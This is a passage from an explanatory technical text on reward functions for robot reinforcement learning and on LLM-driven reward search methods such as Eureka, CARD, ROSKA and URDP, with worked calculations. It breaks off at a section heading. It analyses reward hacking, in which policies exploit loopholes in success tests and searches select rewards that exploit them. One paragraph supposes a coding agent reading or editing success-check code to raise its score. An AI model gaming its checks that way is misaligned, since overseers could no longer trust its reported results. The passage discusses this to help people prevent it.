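Correcting the sign would expose another problem. While the robot carries the first shoe, the code still rewards it for being close to the second. Suppose the second shoe and the target are 60 centimetres apart, and the robot carries the first shoe in a straight line from a point 10 centimetres from the second shoe to a point 10 centimetres from the target. Treat the gripper and the shoe it holds as being at the same point. The corrected term rises by 0.30 because the first shoe is nearer the target, but the approach term for the second shoe falls by 0.30 because the gripper is further from it. The two changes cancel, so the robot gets no net guidance. With the printed sign, the reward per step is 0.60 lower by the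 end of the movement. Rewarding the approach to the second shoe only after the first is in place would fix this.

Stage changes need the same check. The shoebox rewards mostly pass. The lid's reward jumps from about 2 to 5 when the box opens, and a shoe's reward jumps to 4 when it reaches the target. The kind of reward that Seo and colleagues describe may fail. If the reward is the negative distance to the next point, a gripper one centimetre from a phone gets −0.01 per step. When it reaches the phone, the phone's base becomes the next point. If the base is half a metre away, the reward drops to −0.5 even though the robot has made progress. Their code may include a bonus that the short description leaves out.

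### What happens when the task ends

A rule outside the reward function can determine whether the robot should finish the task. Suppose the box is open, the first shoe is on the table, and the robot is holding the second shoe half a metre from the target. Under the printed code, it gets 5 + 4 + 1.39 = 10.39 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward collected forever adds up to 100 times its per-step value, so waiting forever gives a discounted total of about 1,039.

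If the robot places the shoe instead, its reward rises to 13 per step. Ignoring the few steps that placing takes, this adds up to 1,300 if the episode continues. But if success ends the episode, the robot gets 13 only once, so the best policy is to hold the shoe and never place it.

A time limit makes the totals smaller but doesn't remove the problem. With 50 steps left, waiting is worth about 410, and placing the shoe is worth about 513 if the episode continues or 13 if it ends. If placing the shoe ends the episode, a robot that knew exactly how many steps remained would do best to hold the shoe and place it on the last step.

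It is unclear from the published papers which rule applies to RoboHorizon. Chen and colleagues use MV-MWM's settings unless they state otherwise. For MV-MWM, Seo and colleagues list a limit of 150 steps and an early end "when path planner fails", that is, when the software cannot find a way to carry out a movement. They list no early end for success, which suggests that episodes continue after it. But RLBench tasks are designed to end, and the simulator could stop an episode on success without a separate setting.

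In its published equations, RoboHorizon's world model predicts the next state and reward but not whether the episode has ended. If the code matches the equations, the policy's practice sequences may continue past success even when real episodes stop there, and the policy might learn as if the reward of 13 continued.

The simplest way to make finishing worthwhile is to let every episode run to its time limit, so that a robot that has finished continues to collect the highest reward. This uses some simulator time on robots that have nothing left to do. Alternatively, the code can give a final reward larger than what the robot would have collected by waiting, which here means more than 1,039. Such a large reward for one step may make learning unstable.

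Two other repairs look sensible but have side effects:

| Version of the reward | Hold the shoe forever | Place it, and the episode ends | Place it, and the episode continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1,039 | 13 | 1,300 |
| Stage bonuses given only once | 139 | 4 | 4 |
| 13 subtracted at every step | −261 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each stage bonus only once makes the problem worse. The robot still gets 1.39 per step for holding the shoe, which is worth 139 over time, but placing it now gives only 4. Under the printed code, the robot should at least place the shoe if the episode continues, but with this change it should keep holding the shoe whether or not the episode continues.

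Subtracting 13 at every step makes finishing the task the best choice, because every step before success now gives a negative reward. But a robot facing a closed box would get about −11 per step, or roughly −1,100 in total if it never made progress. If a failed movement ends the episode, as it does in MV-MWM, the robot can avoid most of that loss by attempting a movement the path planner cannot carry out. An engineer therefore has to compare the total reward for success with the total for every other way an episode can end.

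Wang and colleagues also warn that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. They call one common result *reward flooding*, which a later section covers.

### Loops

A reward can also encourage a robot to repeat part of a task. Suppose the code gives 1 for every new grasp. The robot can grasp a shoe, drop it at the next step and grasp it again, collecting a reward every second step:

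1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

This is worth more than a single final reward of 13. The printed shoebox code doesn't have this particular loop, because it rewards the robot for each step it holds the shoe, and dropping the shoe lowers the reward.

The classic example is a simulated bicycle that Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described in their 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The program had to balance the bicycle and ride to a distant goal. In early experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start. On a circle 60 metres across, for example, the bicycle is rewarded for getting about 60 metres closer to the goal in half of each lap, then moves the same distance away without penalty. They also noted that circles of a certain size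 are physically stable for a bicycle, so this way of collecting reward was also easy.

One way to prevent the grasping loop is to give the bonus only once per episode, which requires the code to record whether the bonus has already been given. Wang and colleagues make this possible by passing their reward functions a small store of values that lasts for one episode. The shoebox function has no such store and uses only the current state.

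One-time bonuses stop the reward from accumulating, but Wang and colleagues point out that they can still change which behaviour the robot learns. For example, a large bonus for the first grasp could lead the robot to learn a quick, awkward grasp instead of a slower one that lets it finish the task.

### Potential-based shaping

Another solution is to take back the reward for progress whenever the robot loses that progress. *Potential-based shaping* does this with a function Φ, the *potential*, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives this extra reward on top of the reward for the task itself:

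F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the grasping loop, let Φ be 1 while the robot holds the shoe and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.99, grasping the shoe gives 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99, and dropping it gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1. The drop comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.99, and the loop's rewards sum to zero however often the robot repeats it.

The same cancellation happens along any path. The extra reward at the first step includes +γΦ(s₁), where s₁ is the second state the robot visits. The extra reward at the next step, after discounting, includes −γΦ(s₁). Each state in between cancels in this way, so over T steps only the two ends remain:

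F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁ = γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The subscript in the last discounted term on the left means the step just before T. As the episode gets longer, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, leaving only −Φ(first state). The robot cannot change its first state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount, and the policies rank as they did under the task reward alone.

This would also fix the shoebox reward's problem with endings. Suppose the robot gets a task reward of 1 for finishing, and Φ is the total the printed code calculates, including its sign error. While the robot is holding the second shoe half a metre from the target, Φ is 10.39. From there, the extra rewards add up to −10.39 whether the robot waits forever or places the shoe, but placing it also earns the task reward. Finishing is therefore better by exactly 1 whether or not the episode continues, as long as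 Φ counts as zero once an episode has ended.

The sign error in Φ would still make carrying the shoe harder for the robot to learn, but it could not change which policy is best. For the bicycle, Φ could be the negative distance to the goal, so riding away would lose about as much reward as riding towards it had gained.

The discount factor in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, each pass through the grasping loop earns 1 and then loses a discounted 0.99, for a gain of 0.01. Over an endless episode these gains add up to about 0.5, compared with 50 for the original bonus, so leaving out the discount does much less harm here than leaving out the subtraction.

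### What the theorem assumes

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their theorem covers tasks in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state, the action and chance. If Φ depends only on the state and the formula uses the same discount factor as the learning algorithm, a policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it.

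If an episode stops after 150 steps and the code does not count Φ as zero there, γ¹⁵⁰Φ(final state) remains in the total reward. With γ at 0.99, a final state with a potential of 13 leaves about 2.9, more than the task reward of 1. The robot might then learn to stop in a high-potential state instead of finishing the task. Counting Φ as zero at every real ending prevents this. If the time limit only cuts off a task that would otherwise continue, the learning algorithm can instead estimate the reward that would have followed.

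The theorem doesn't guarantee how quickly the robot will learn. It concerns the best possible policy, and a real training run may stop at a much worse one. Adding a potential also won't fix errors in the engineer's original task reward, such as a success test that accepts a shoe the robot is still holding.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any extra reward that depends on the states and action but does not have this form changes the best policy in at least one task, though not necessarily in every task. For example, the printed shoebox reward has no potential-based guarantee, but its best policy probably still puts both shoes at the target if episodes continue after success.

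Generated rewards usually lack the guarantee because the language model isn't required to use the formula. Wang and colleagues say their own generated rewards lack it; these leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for standing still. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about rewards based on camera images. It notes that researchers often take a model's score for how well an image matches a description and add it directly to the task reward, which can change the best policy.

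An engineer could ask the language model to write only Φ and have fixed code calculate F. The model could still write one term for each stage, and a mistake in one of them would affect learning without changing the goal. The engineer would have to supply a correct reward for finishing, and the code would have to store the previous value of Φ. The robot might learn more slowly, because this approach weakens the incentive that a large bonus at every step provides.

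### How demonstrations could hide a faulty reward

RoboHorizon completed the shoebox task in more than a third of attempts, even though its printed reward has faults. The team may have trained on different code. If episodes continue after success, the policy might also have learned the task from the printed code despite the wrong sign, because the best policy under that code still places both shoes.

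The imitation loss that Chen and colleagues added could also explain the result. In the recorded demonstrations, the expert carries each shoe towards the table, so this loss would push the policy to do the same while the printed reward pushed it the other way. The loss could also get the policy to the edge of the lid, where the reward gives no guidance. If the imitation loss were strong enough, the success rate would look acceptable and nobody would have a reason to reread the code.

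Results from Seo and colleagues make this plausible. They trained a version of MV-MWM by imitation, without reinforcement learning, on 100 demonstrations per task. It succeeded in 64.48% of attempts on five short tasks, so demonstrations alone can teach a policy a good deal. But that version chose the gripper's next position, whereas their reinforcement-learning policy chose small movements. Also, none of the tasks was as long as emptying a shoebox.

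They also removed the imitation loss from their usual system on two short tasks. The robot learned more slowly at first but eventually reached about the same success rate. This shows that imitation was not essential when the hand-made reward was good enough to learn from. They did not test a faulty reward, so we don't know what happens when the reward encourages the wrong behavior.

One could test this directly by training four versions of RoboHorizon, with either the printed or the corrected reward, and with or without the imitation loss. If correcting the reward helped much more without the imitation loss, that would be good evidence that the demonstrations had been compensating for the reward's errors. Chen and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

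### A short checklist

Most of these checks need only a calculator or a few lines of test code:

- Calculate the reward for the starting state, the finished state and at least one state in each stage. Finishing should score highest.
- Change one distance or angle at a time and check that the reward moves in the right direction. Then move the robot along a realistic path and look for terms that cancel each other.
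- Find the line of code for every condition in the plan, including the order of the stages and the release of the last object.
- Compare the reward just before and just after each stage is complete.
- Find out what ends an episode, then compare the total reward for finishing with the totals for waiting and for failing early.
- Look for anything the robot can undo and repeat, such as a grasp, and add up one full cycle with the discount.
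- If the reward uses a potential, check the discount factor and the value of Φ at the end of an episode.
- Save the exact code used for each training run, so that anyone investigating a strange result can read the right version.

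## Improving a reward by training on it and revising it

A robot may learn nothing from a reward that passes every check on paper, because nobody can work out by hand how a learning algorithm will respond to it. The surest test is to train a policy on the reward and see what the robot learns. In the work of Xie and colleagues, a person watched the trained robot and told GPT-4 what to change. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) replaced the person with a program that runs the whole cycle of training, scoring and revision.

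### The search loop

Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the variables a reward can read. The prompt has general advice on writing rewards, but no example from another task and no ready-made terms. GPT-4 doesn't see the code for the success signal. The search then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each independently of the others.
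2. The program trains a new policy on each function that runs, using PPO.
3. It scores each policy with the success signal.
4. It keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and summarises that training run in text.
5. GPT-4 reads the winning reward and the summary, and writes 16 revisions.

The search lasts five rounds and returns the best reward from any of them. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches for each task, in case one got stuck.

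Writing 16 candidate rewards raises the chance of getting at least one good one. If each candidate independently has a 10% chance of being good, the chance that at least one of the 16 is good is 81%.

The training summary lists the value of every reward component at regular points during training, along with the success score and episode length. The prompt explains how to read these numbers. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function. If a component hardly changes, the policy isn't learning from it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it.

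In one published example, a humanoid robot must run as fast as possible. Late in training, the speed term in its reward had reached 204, while the posture term had stayed near 3.27, too small to matter much. GPT-4 rescaled both terms, so the same speed was now worth about 2.9 and the same posture about 1.13. It also added a penalty on effort, and the score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

When Ma and colleagues removed the component values and gave GPT-4 only the success scores, the average result on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The loss was larger for robots with many joints. They also found that two rounds of 16 candidates produced better rewards than a single round of 32, so revising rewards helped more than generating extra first attempts.

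### How the rewards compare with expert ones

The experiments covered 29 simulated tasks. Nine came with the Isaac Gym simulator and included running, balancing a pole and opening a cabinet. The other 20 came from a benchmark called Dexterity and used a pair of five-fingered hands for jobs such as passing an object or opening a bottle. The researchers who built the tasks had written a reward for each.

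Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert ones on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks, or 24 of 29 (83%) in total. The abstract's claim that Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of the tasks therefore seems to count ties.

The benchmark's designers had tuned the training settings for the expert rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage. Eureka also had an advantage, because it chose its rewards using the same success signal that later decided the comparison. Its lead was smaller in later reruns. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reran Eureka with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, and it averaged 46.6% success on the Dexterity tasks, against 45.9% for the expert rewards. *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) reran it with GPT-4o and only six candidates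 per round, and it did clearly worse than the expert reward on one of six tasks, turning an object with the palm facing down.

Ma and colleagues also computed the correlation between the generated and expert rewards across all the situations a policy encountered during training. Most of the generated rewards that beat the expert ones correlated only weakly with them, and a few correlated negatively. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks, and Ma and colleagues suggest that expert rewards for these tasks leave more room for improvement.

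Two rewards can be weakly correlated and still teach the same behavior, because potential-based shaping can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy. A negative correlation isn't always a sign of a clever new design either, although Ma and colleagues present two examples that way. One of these rewards is for turning an object to a target orientation. It has a correlation of −0.26 and scored 1.45 on a scale where the expert reward scores 1. Its code compares two orientations, each written as four numbers (a quaternion). Reversing all four signs gives the same orientation, but the code gives 1.65 for a match with the signs reversed and only 1 for an exact match, the same as for an object turned 180 degrees from the target. This part of the reward looks like a mistake, though the policy learned the task despite it.

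### The cost of a search

One search trains up to 5 × 16 = 80 policies, so five searches train up to 400. The final evaluation adds five more, which brings the maximum to 405 training runs per task, or 11,745 for all 29 tasks.

Ma and colleagues report that each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards. This was possible because Isaac Gym simulates many robots at once on a graphics card. A search would take much longer with slower training. Xie and colleagues needed up to ten hours to train one ManiSkill policy, and at that rate 80 runs would take 800 hours, or about 33 days on one card. At RoboHorizon's 12 hours per run, they would take 40 days.

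The later methods save work by skipping some training runs, reusing trained policies, or leaving the choice of numbers to other software.

### Testing a reward on old attempts

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that writes one reward at a time and revises it twice. After the first training run, CARD stores some of the robot's attempts and labels each one a success or a failure. It tests every revised reward on these attempts before training on it. If the successes don't usually earn more per step than the failures (the passing threshold was 0.8), CARD skips the training and sends GPT-4 the comparison.

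The team tried CARD on six tasks from Meta-World and six from ManiSkill2, and it matched or beat the expert rewards on ten of the 12. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Most of that difference comes from writing three rewards instead of dozens. Sun and colleagues don't say how many training runs the test avoided, but it could have avoided at most two per task, since each task had only two revisions.

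The test can also pass a reward that favours waiting over finishing, as the shoebox reward does if success ends the episode. This happens because the test compares average reward per step, so that long failures don't score higher just for being long, while the policy learns to maximise the total. For example, a robot might earn 1.2 per step for 50 steps by finishing, or 1 per step for 150 steps by hovering near the goal. Finishing has the higher average, but hovering has the higher total (150 against 60, ignoring discounting).

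Stored attempts also cannot reveal a loophole that no earlier policy has found. The test is best at rejecting obviously wrong rewards, which is still useful when a training run takes ten hours.

A third round of revision helped on two of the harder tasks, unlocking a door and sweeping an object into a hole, but clearly hurt performance on pressing a handle and turning a tap. Because another round can make the reward worse, anyone using such a loop has reason to keep the earlier versions.

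### Keeping the trained policy

Eureka throws away every policy it trains and starts the next from scratch. Huang and colleagues keep the best one. Their system, ROSKA, mixes its network weights with random ones:

new policy = α × best policy so far + (1 − α) × random policy

The new policy is a copy of the old one when α is 1 and starts from scratch when α is 0. A copy has useful skills but may adapt poorly to a new reward, so ROSKA searches for a good α. For each reward, it tries 12 values and trains each mixture for 200 epochs (rounds of gathering data and updating the policy). All six candidates then train for 300 more epochs, and the best trains for another 2,500.

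The paper gives enough detail to calculate the total number of training epochs. With six candidates per round, five rounds and 3,000 epochs per policy, Eureka takes 90,000 epochs. ROSKA takes 5,500 in the first round and 18,700 in each of the other four, or 80,300 in total. This is only 11% fewer, because the search for α uses most of the epochs saved by the shorter training runs.

The gain in performance was much larger. On six Isaac tasks, ROSKA scored on average 95.3% higher than Eureka, after adjusting for the different scales. A version that used 56% of Eureka's epochs roughly matched Eureka on two of the three tasks tested and did better on the third.

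It is less clear that ROSKA finds better rewards. Its final policy may have trained for 15,000 epochs, 3,000 in each of five rounds, although the mixing erases some of what the policy learned. Each Eureka policy trained for only 3,000. On one hand-rotation task, starting afresh each round scored 9.56, copying the old policy scored 21.58, and searching for α scored 24.34, so most of the improvement came from carrying the policy forward. On the humanoid task, plain copying did worse than starting afresh, so the mixing seems to matter.

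The final reward worked for a policy that had already trained on several earlier rewards, but it may not teach a new policy. An engineer who wants to retrain the robot later would need to save the whole sequence of rewards and policies.

### Separating the choices

Writing a reward function means choosing which variables to read, what terms to build from them and how much weight to give each term. Eureka has GPT-4 make all these choices at once. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran Eureka, performance got worse during the search in 23% of Isaac cases. In three-quarters of those, the model had changed only numbers in the reward. Sometimes it went back and forth between the same few settings. This may be partly because Eureka's prompt includes only the latest winning reward, so the model has no record of its earlier attempts.

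In URDP, the language model chooses the reward terms and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. Bayesian optimisation is a standard technique for tuning numbers when each trial takes a lot of time or computation. It uses the results so far to estimate which untested settings are most promising, tries one and updates the estimate.

URDP also measures how much the candidates agree before it trains anything. If 12 of 16 candidates contain nearly the same term, that term gets an uncertainty of 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The program drops candidates whose terms duplicate another's and uses the uncertainties to guide the tuning. Agreement can mislead, however, because a mistake that the model makes every time would get an uncertainty of 0, and a necessary term that it always leaves out would not be scored.

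Across 35 tasks, URDP did better than Eureka with the same number of training runs. Its average success rate was 67.5% on Dexterity, against 46.6% for Eureka, and 79.2% on ManiSkill2, against 44.9%. It also reached its best result sooner, using 52.4% as many runs as Eureka according to the paper. That figure gives the three benchmarks equal weight, although one has 20 tasks and another has six. Weighting every task equally gives about 61%.

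*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines similar techniques, using uncertainty in the code to find ambiguous terms and Bayesian optimisation to tune the terms independently. Independent tuning could work poorly for staged rewards, where terms often interact. In the corrected shoebox reward, for example, the term for carrying one shoe cancels the term for approaching the other, which can't be seen by studying either term alone.

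*Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the variables used in the reward. The system alternates between choosing new variables and finding better ways to use the current ones, but it keeps choosing variables while success is low. It gives the model a table covering the whole search, which records how often each variable has appeared and how much success it has been part of. Credit is split equally among a reward's variables, so if a reward with four variables succeeds 80% of the time, each gets a credit of 0.2, including any that made no difference.

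With the same 16 candidates and five rounds as Eureka, this method did better than Eureka on nine of the 20 Dexterity tasks, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. Heng and colleagues blame the worse results on a success threshold that was too high, and lowering it reversed two of them. But they chose those two tasks because the method had done badly on them, so the claim needs a new test.

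| Method | Candidates and rounds | Tasks | Reported cost compared with Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (Ma and colleagues) | 16 × 5 | 29 | – |
| CARD (Sun and colleagues) | One reward, revised twice | 12 | 2% of the tokens |
| ROSKA (Huang and colleagues) | 6 × 5 | 6 | 89% of the training epochs |
| URDP (Yang, Zhou and colleagues) | Varies | 35 | 52% of the training runs |
| Variable search (Heng and colleagues) | 16 × 5 | 20 | About the same |

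### When the success signal is wrong

All five methods depend on the success signal to decide which rewards or attempts are good. If that signal is wrong, the search favours rewards that exploit the error.

A bigger search is more likely to find a good reward, but it is also more likely to find a flaw in the success test. The earlier calculation about 16 candidates applies here too. Suppose each candidate has a 10% chance of producing a policy that passes the test by a trick, and that the trick scores higher than doing the task properly. Training on one reward then produces the trick 10% of the time, while picking the best of 16 selects it 81% of the time. With 80 candidates, it is almost certain.

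Some of the success tests that Ma and colleagues print have obvious gaps. In one Dexterity task, the hands must pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but the test checks only that the spout is within 5 centimetres of the bucket, so a robot can pass without tipping the kettle. In one experiment on this task, GPT-4 revised an expert reward once and raised the success rate from 11% to 91%. The robot may also have poured the water, but those percentages measure only how often the spout got close to the bucket. Similarly, the test for stacking two blocks checks where the blocks are but not whether the hands have let go.

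The description of one door task, DoorCloseOutward, asks for a closed door to be opened, while its test appears to require a closed door. Eureka's search still satisfied the test, reaching 96% according to Heng and colleagues. The task's name, which was in the prompt, may have helped GPT-4 infer the goal.

Heng and colleagues try to remove such conflicts before the search begins. A separate model call compares the description with the test and rewrites them to agree, which improved results only slightly in their experiments. The same call can also write a success test for a new task, but a person should still check it, because the same misinterpretation of the task could end up in both the reward and the test.

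An engineer who gives the whole loop to a general coding agent should also prevent it from reading or editing the code that checks for success. Otherwise, the agent could read the code and write rewards that exploit its gaps, or edit the code to change the score.

Even a correct success signal can't separate two policies with the same score. If one robot places a cup gently and another drops it from a height, both score the same as long as the cups end up in the right place. Eureka replaces its best reward only when a new one scores strictly higher, so it would pass over a later reward that produced a gentler policy but only tied. Ma and colleagues saw the limits of their signal with the running humanoid, which they scored by speed alone. When they replaced the automatic summaries with written comments from a person, the new policy ran a little slower. A large majority of the 20 people shown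 videos of both policies preferred the slower one, which had a steadier gait. Later sections cover revision guided by video and by named types of failure.

The score can also hide mistakes in the code. In one published example, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning an object too fast:

penalty = exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) when speed is above 5, otherwise 0

The penalty is close to 1 just above the limit but falls to 0.007 at a speed of 5.5, so the robot can avoid it by spinning faster. Eureka kept this reward because the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. That rise might have been luck, because Eureka trains only one policy per candidate, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments its scores on the same task had a standard deviation of 2.17. With that much variation, the best of 16 equally good rewards would score nearly four points above their average by chance. Training two or three policies on each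 of the leading candidates would make the choice more reliable but would require more runs.

ROSKA's published reward for the same task has a speed "penalty" that is largest when the object is still. It also includes the same orientation term twice under different names. The policy did well anyway, so a high score is poor evidence that every line of the reward is right. A harmless mistake may become harmful when someone reuses the code on another robot.

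### How far this works on long tasks

These experiments provide little evidence about tasks with many stages, because most of the tasks involve one or two steps, such as running, turning an object or opening a drawer. Stacking blocks with two hands is among the longer ones, and Heng and colleagues reached a success rate of only 35% on it. Huang and colleagues leave long tasks to future work.

Eureka's most impressive result is training a simulated hand to spin a pen. Ma and colleagues first trained the policy to turn the pen to random orientations, then used the same reward to train it on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the sequence from the start never completed a single cycle. This difference supports breaking a hard task into parts, but the researchers chose the parts, and the robot repeats one skill instead of combining several.

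The search is also likely to struggle as tasks gain stages. Suppose a generated reward has a 70% chance of handling each stage well enough for the robot to get through it, and that the stages are independent. With five stages, about 17% of rewards lead to a finished task, and a round of 16 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. With ten stages, the share falls to under 3%, and the chance of finding one in a round falls to 37%. When every candidate fails, a success signal that checks only the finished task gives them all zero, so a reward that got the robot through nine stages ranks no higher than one that got it through none. The model can still use the component values to revise a reward, but the program has no sound way to choose which reward to revise.

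One solution is to count completed stages in the success signal, but such a test has to be written carefully. The success test for a Dexterity task in which the robot pushes two blocks to their targets already gives partial credit. It gives 1 when both blocks are in place and 0.5 when only the left one is, but 0 when only the right one is, although the robot has done just as much of the task.

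## Telling from a training run why a reward failed

When every candidate reward fails, the success score doesn't show what to change. Wang and colleagues look for the cause in the training log. Their program briefly trains a policy on a generated reward, compares how much reward the policy collected with how often it succeeded, and sends a language model a warning about the likely fault.

Their tests are much simpler than long manipulation tasks. Nine are MiniGrid puzzles, most of them with keys and doors, and two ask a simulated arm to reach a point without picking anything up. Two more, with a running and a hopping robot, show where the method breaks down. The puzzle they examine most closely is DoorKey-8×8, in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, documents the task's own reward for success:

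reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed)

Failure earns 0, a slow success as little as 0.1, and a quick success almost 1. The generated code adds its own bonuses to this reward.

### Flooding, interface errors and weak shaping

*Reward flooding* happens when small rewards at every step together outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated function gave 0.02 for each step forward on DoorKey-8×8. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

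A rough calculation shows why. On a block of four squares, the agent alternates between stepping and turning, so it earns 0.02 every second action. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth about 1.0. Reaching the goal in 30 actions, 20 of them forward steps, is worth at most about 1.1, ignoring other bonuses. The two are nearly equal, but the agent can start circling immediately, while it has to find the key and the door before it can get the larger reward. In the training log, the average reward per episode rises while the success rate stays low.

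Flooding can be less obvious than this. Another reward function for the same task gave 0.25 once for opening the door and 0.01 per step for holding the key until the door opened. Holding the key for another 29 steps earns slightly more than opening the door. An agent that has never reached the goal therefore loses reward by opening the door early, much as the Lego-stacking arm lost reward by letting go of its brick.

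An *interface error* is a mistake about how the simulator works. In MiniGrid, action 2 moves the agent forward, 3 picks up an object and 5 opens a door. Generated code sometimes confused these numbers or read values that the interface didn't provide. Documentation can add to the confusion. The action table on the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page lists action 5 as unused, although the agent needs it to open the doors.

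Interface errors can show up in the log in different ways. If a bonus is attached to the wrong action, the robot may receive it constantly, which looks like flooding, or never, which looks like a bonus that is too small. The average reward can't distinguish these cases, but a record of each reward term usually can, because a term that is zero in every episode is easy to spot.

These errors became much rarer once the prompt fully described the actions, the observations and the available values. Wang and colleagues found no invalid action numbers or undocumented values in any function they tested after that change. Their automated check would probably still miss a function that uses a valid number for the wrong purpose, such as one that rewards action 5 as if it picked up the key.

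*Weak shaping* means that the bonuses are too small to guide the agent, so both reward and success stay close to zero. This was the rarest fault and the hardest to identify, because the log looks the same when the bonuses are large enough but the agent needs more training. An agent that never finds the key gets no bonus for it, however large the bonus is.

When the team sorted failed rewards by type, interface errors were the most common fault in MiniGrid and flooding was the most common in the simulated robot tasks. The team assigned the reference labels itself, so these results are only a rough guide. For someone training a robot arm, flooding is probably the first thing to look for.

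### The rules and the revision loop

The program uses two numbers from each short training run, plus the change in the success rate when the run is long enough:

| Warning | Average reward per episode | Success rate | Other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Learning has stalled | Any | 10% to 70% | More than 1,000 episodes, with success up by less than 5 percentage points |

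It then works as follows:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, writes a reward function from a description of the task.
2. The program trains a new policy on it for 500 episodes. This short run is called a *probe*.
3. If the success rate reaches 95%, the program skips to step 5.
4. Otherwise, Haiku receives its code, the two numbers, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and writes a revision. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has run three probes.
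5. The program trains a new policy on the latest function for 3,000 episodes.

This takes at most four model calls and 4,500 episodes, not counting retries when the code fails to run. But the third revision goes into full training without a probe, and the program doesn't go back to an earlier function if a revision makes things worse.

The thresholds also have gaps. If an agent always collects 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door but never reaches the goal, its average reward is 0.45, which triggers no warning. If it then starts reaching the goal in 15% of episodes and earns about 0.9 more each time, the average rises to about 0.59 and triggers the hacking warning, even though the agent has improved. The third rule can't apply after a 500-episode probe.

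The cut-off of 0.5 suits a task whose own reward is at most 1. But the shoebox reward gives 5 per step for an open lid, so any robot that opened the box would exceed the cut-off at once. An engineer could instead compare the average reward of failed episodes with that of a successful one, perhaps taken from a demonstration.

One published series of revisions began with the function that rewarded holding the key. The success rate rose from 29% in the first probe to 67% and then 78%, and reached 99% after full training on the third revision. The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others because that policy trained on six times as many episodes.

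Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to tracking how far the agent has moved across the grid. The final function as printed records the furthest column reached but never rewards the agent for reaching it. It gives only 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door, and penalizes standing still for more than 60 steps. If they used the code as printed, removing the holding bonus probably mattered more than the new tracking.

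### Where revision helped and where it didn't

The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged across ten runs. Each run used a different generated reward and a different *random seed*, the number that determines random elements such as the network's starting weights.

| Task | Task reward only | One generated reward | After revision | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
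| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find a key and fetch an object | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup: unlock a door and fetch a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: the same, with a ball in the way | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| LavaGap: reach a goal without touching lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms: find a goal in one of four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
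| FetchReach: move a robot gripper to a point | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |

The gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor are large, but on LavaGap and FourRooms the agent did better without any added reward. Even the hand-written reward lowered the success rate on FourRooms. That task has no intermediate step, such as finding a key, so there is little useful progress for a bonus to reward, and the bonus may distract the agent. Results varied a lot between runs, so although a single generated reward fairly clearly hurt performance on both tasks, it is not clear that the reward still did so after revision.

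BlockedUnlockPickup is the closest of these to a long manipulation task, since the agent has to move a ball, collect a key, open a door and fetch a box, in that order. No method got above 1% on it. Revision seems to have helped most when the agent could already complete some of the task and the reward was limiting its progress.

The revised rewards were also tested with more training, because each probe added 500 episodes. When Wang and colleagues trained on the first generated reward for the full 4,500 episodes, success stayed at 57.9% on DoorKey-8×8 but rose from 31.2% to 54.8% on KeyCorridor. A fairer estimate of the gain from revision on KeyCorridor is therefore about 32 percentage points instead of 55.

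Even that may be too high. Five smaller tests of the same procedure on KeyCorridor, with up to five runs each, gave averages between 35% and 71%, well below the headline 86.7%. In one of them, removing the simulator's written descriptions of events, such as a message that the agent had picked up the key, raised success from 55.2% to 86.8%. Some of the generated functions had apparently relied too heavily on those descriptions.

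### How much the warnings contributed

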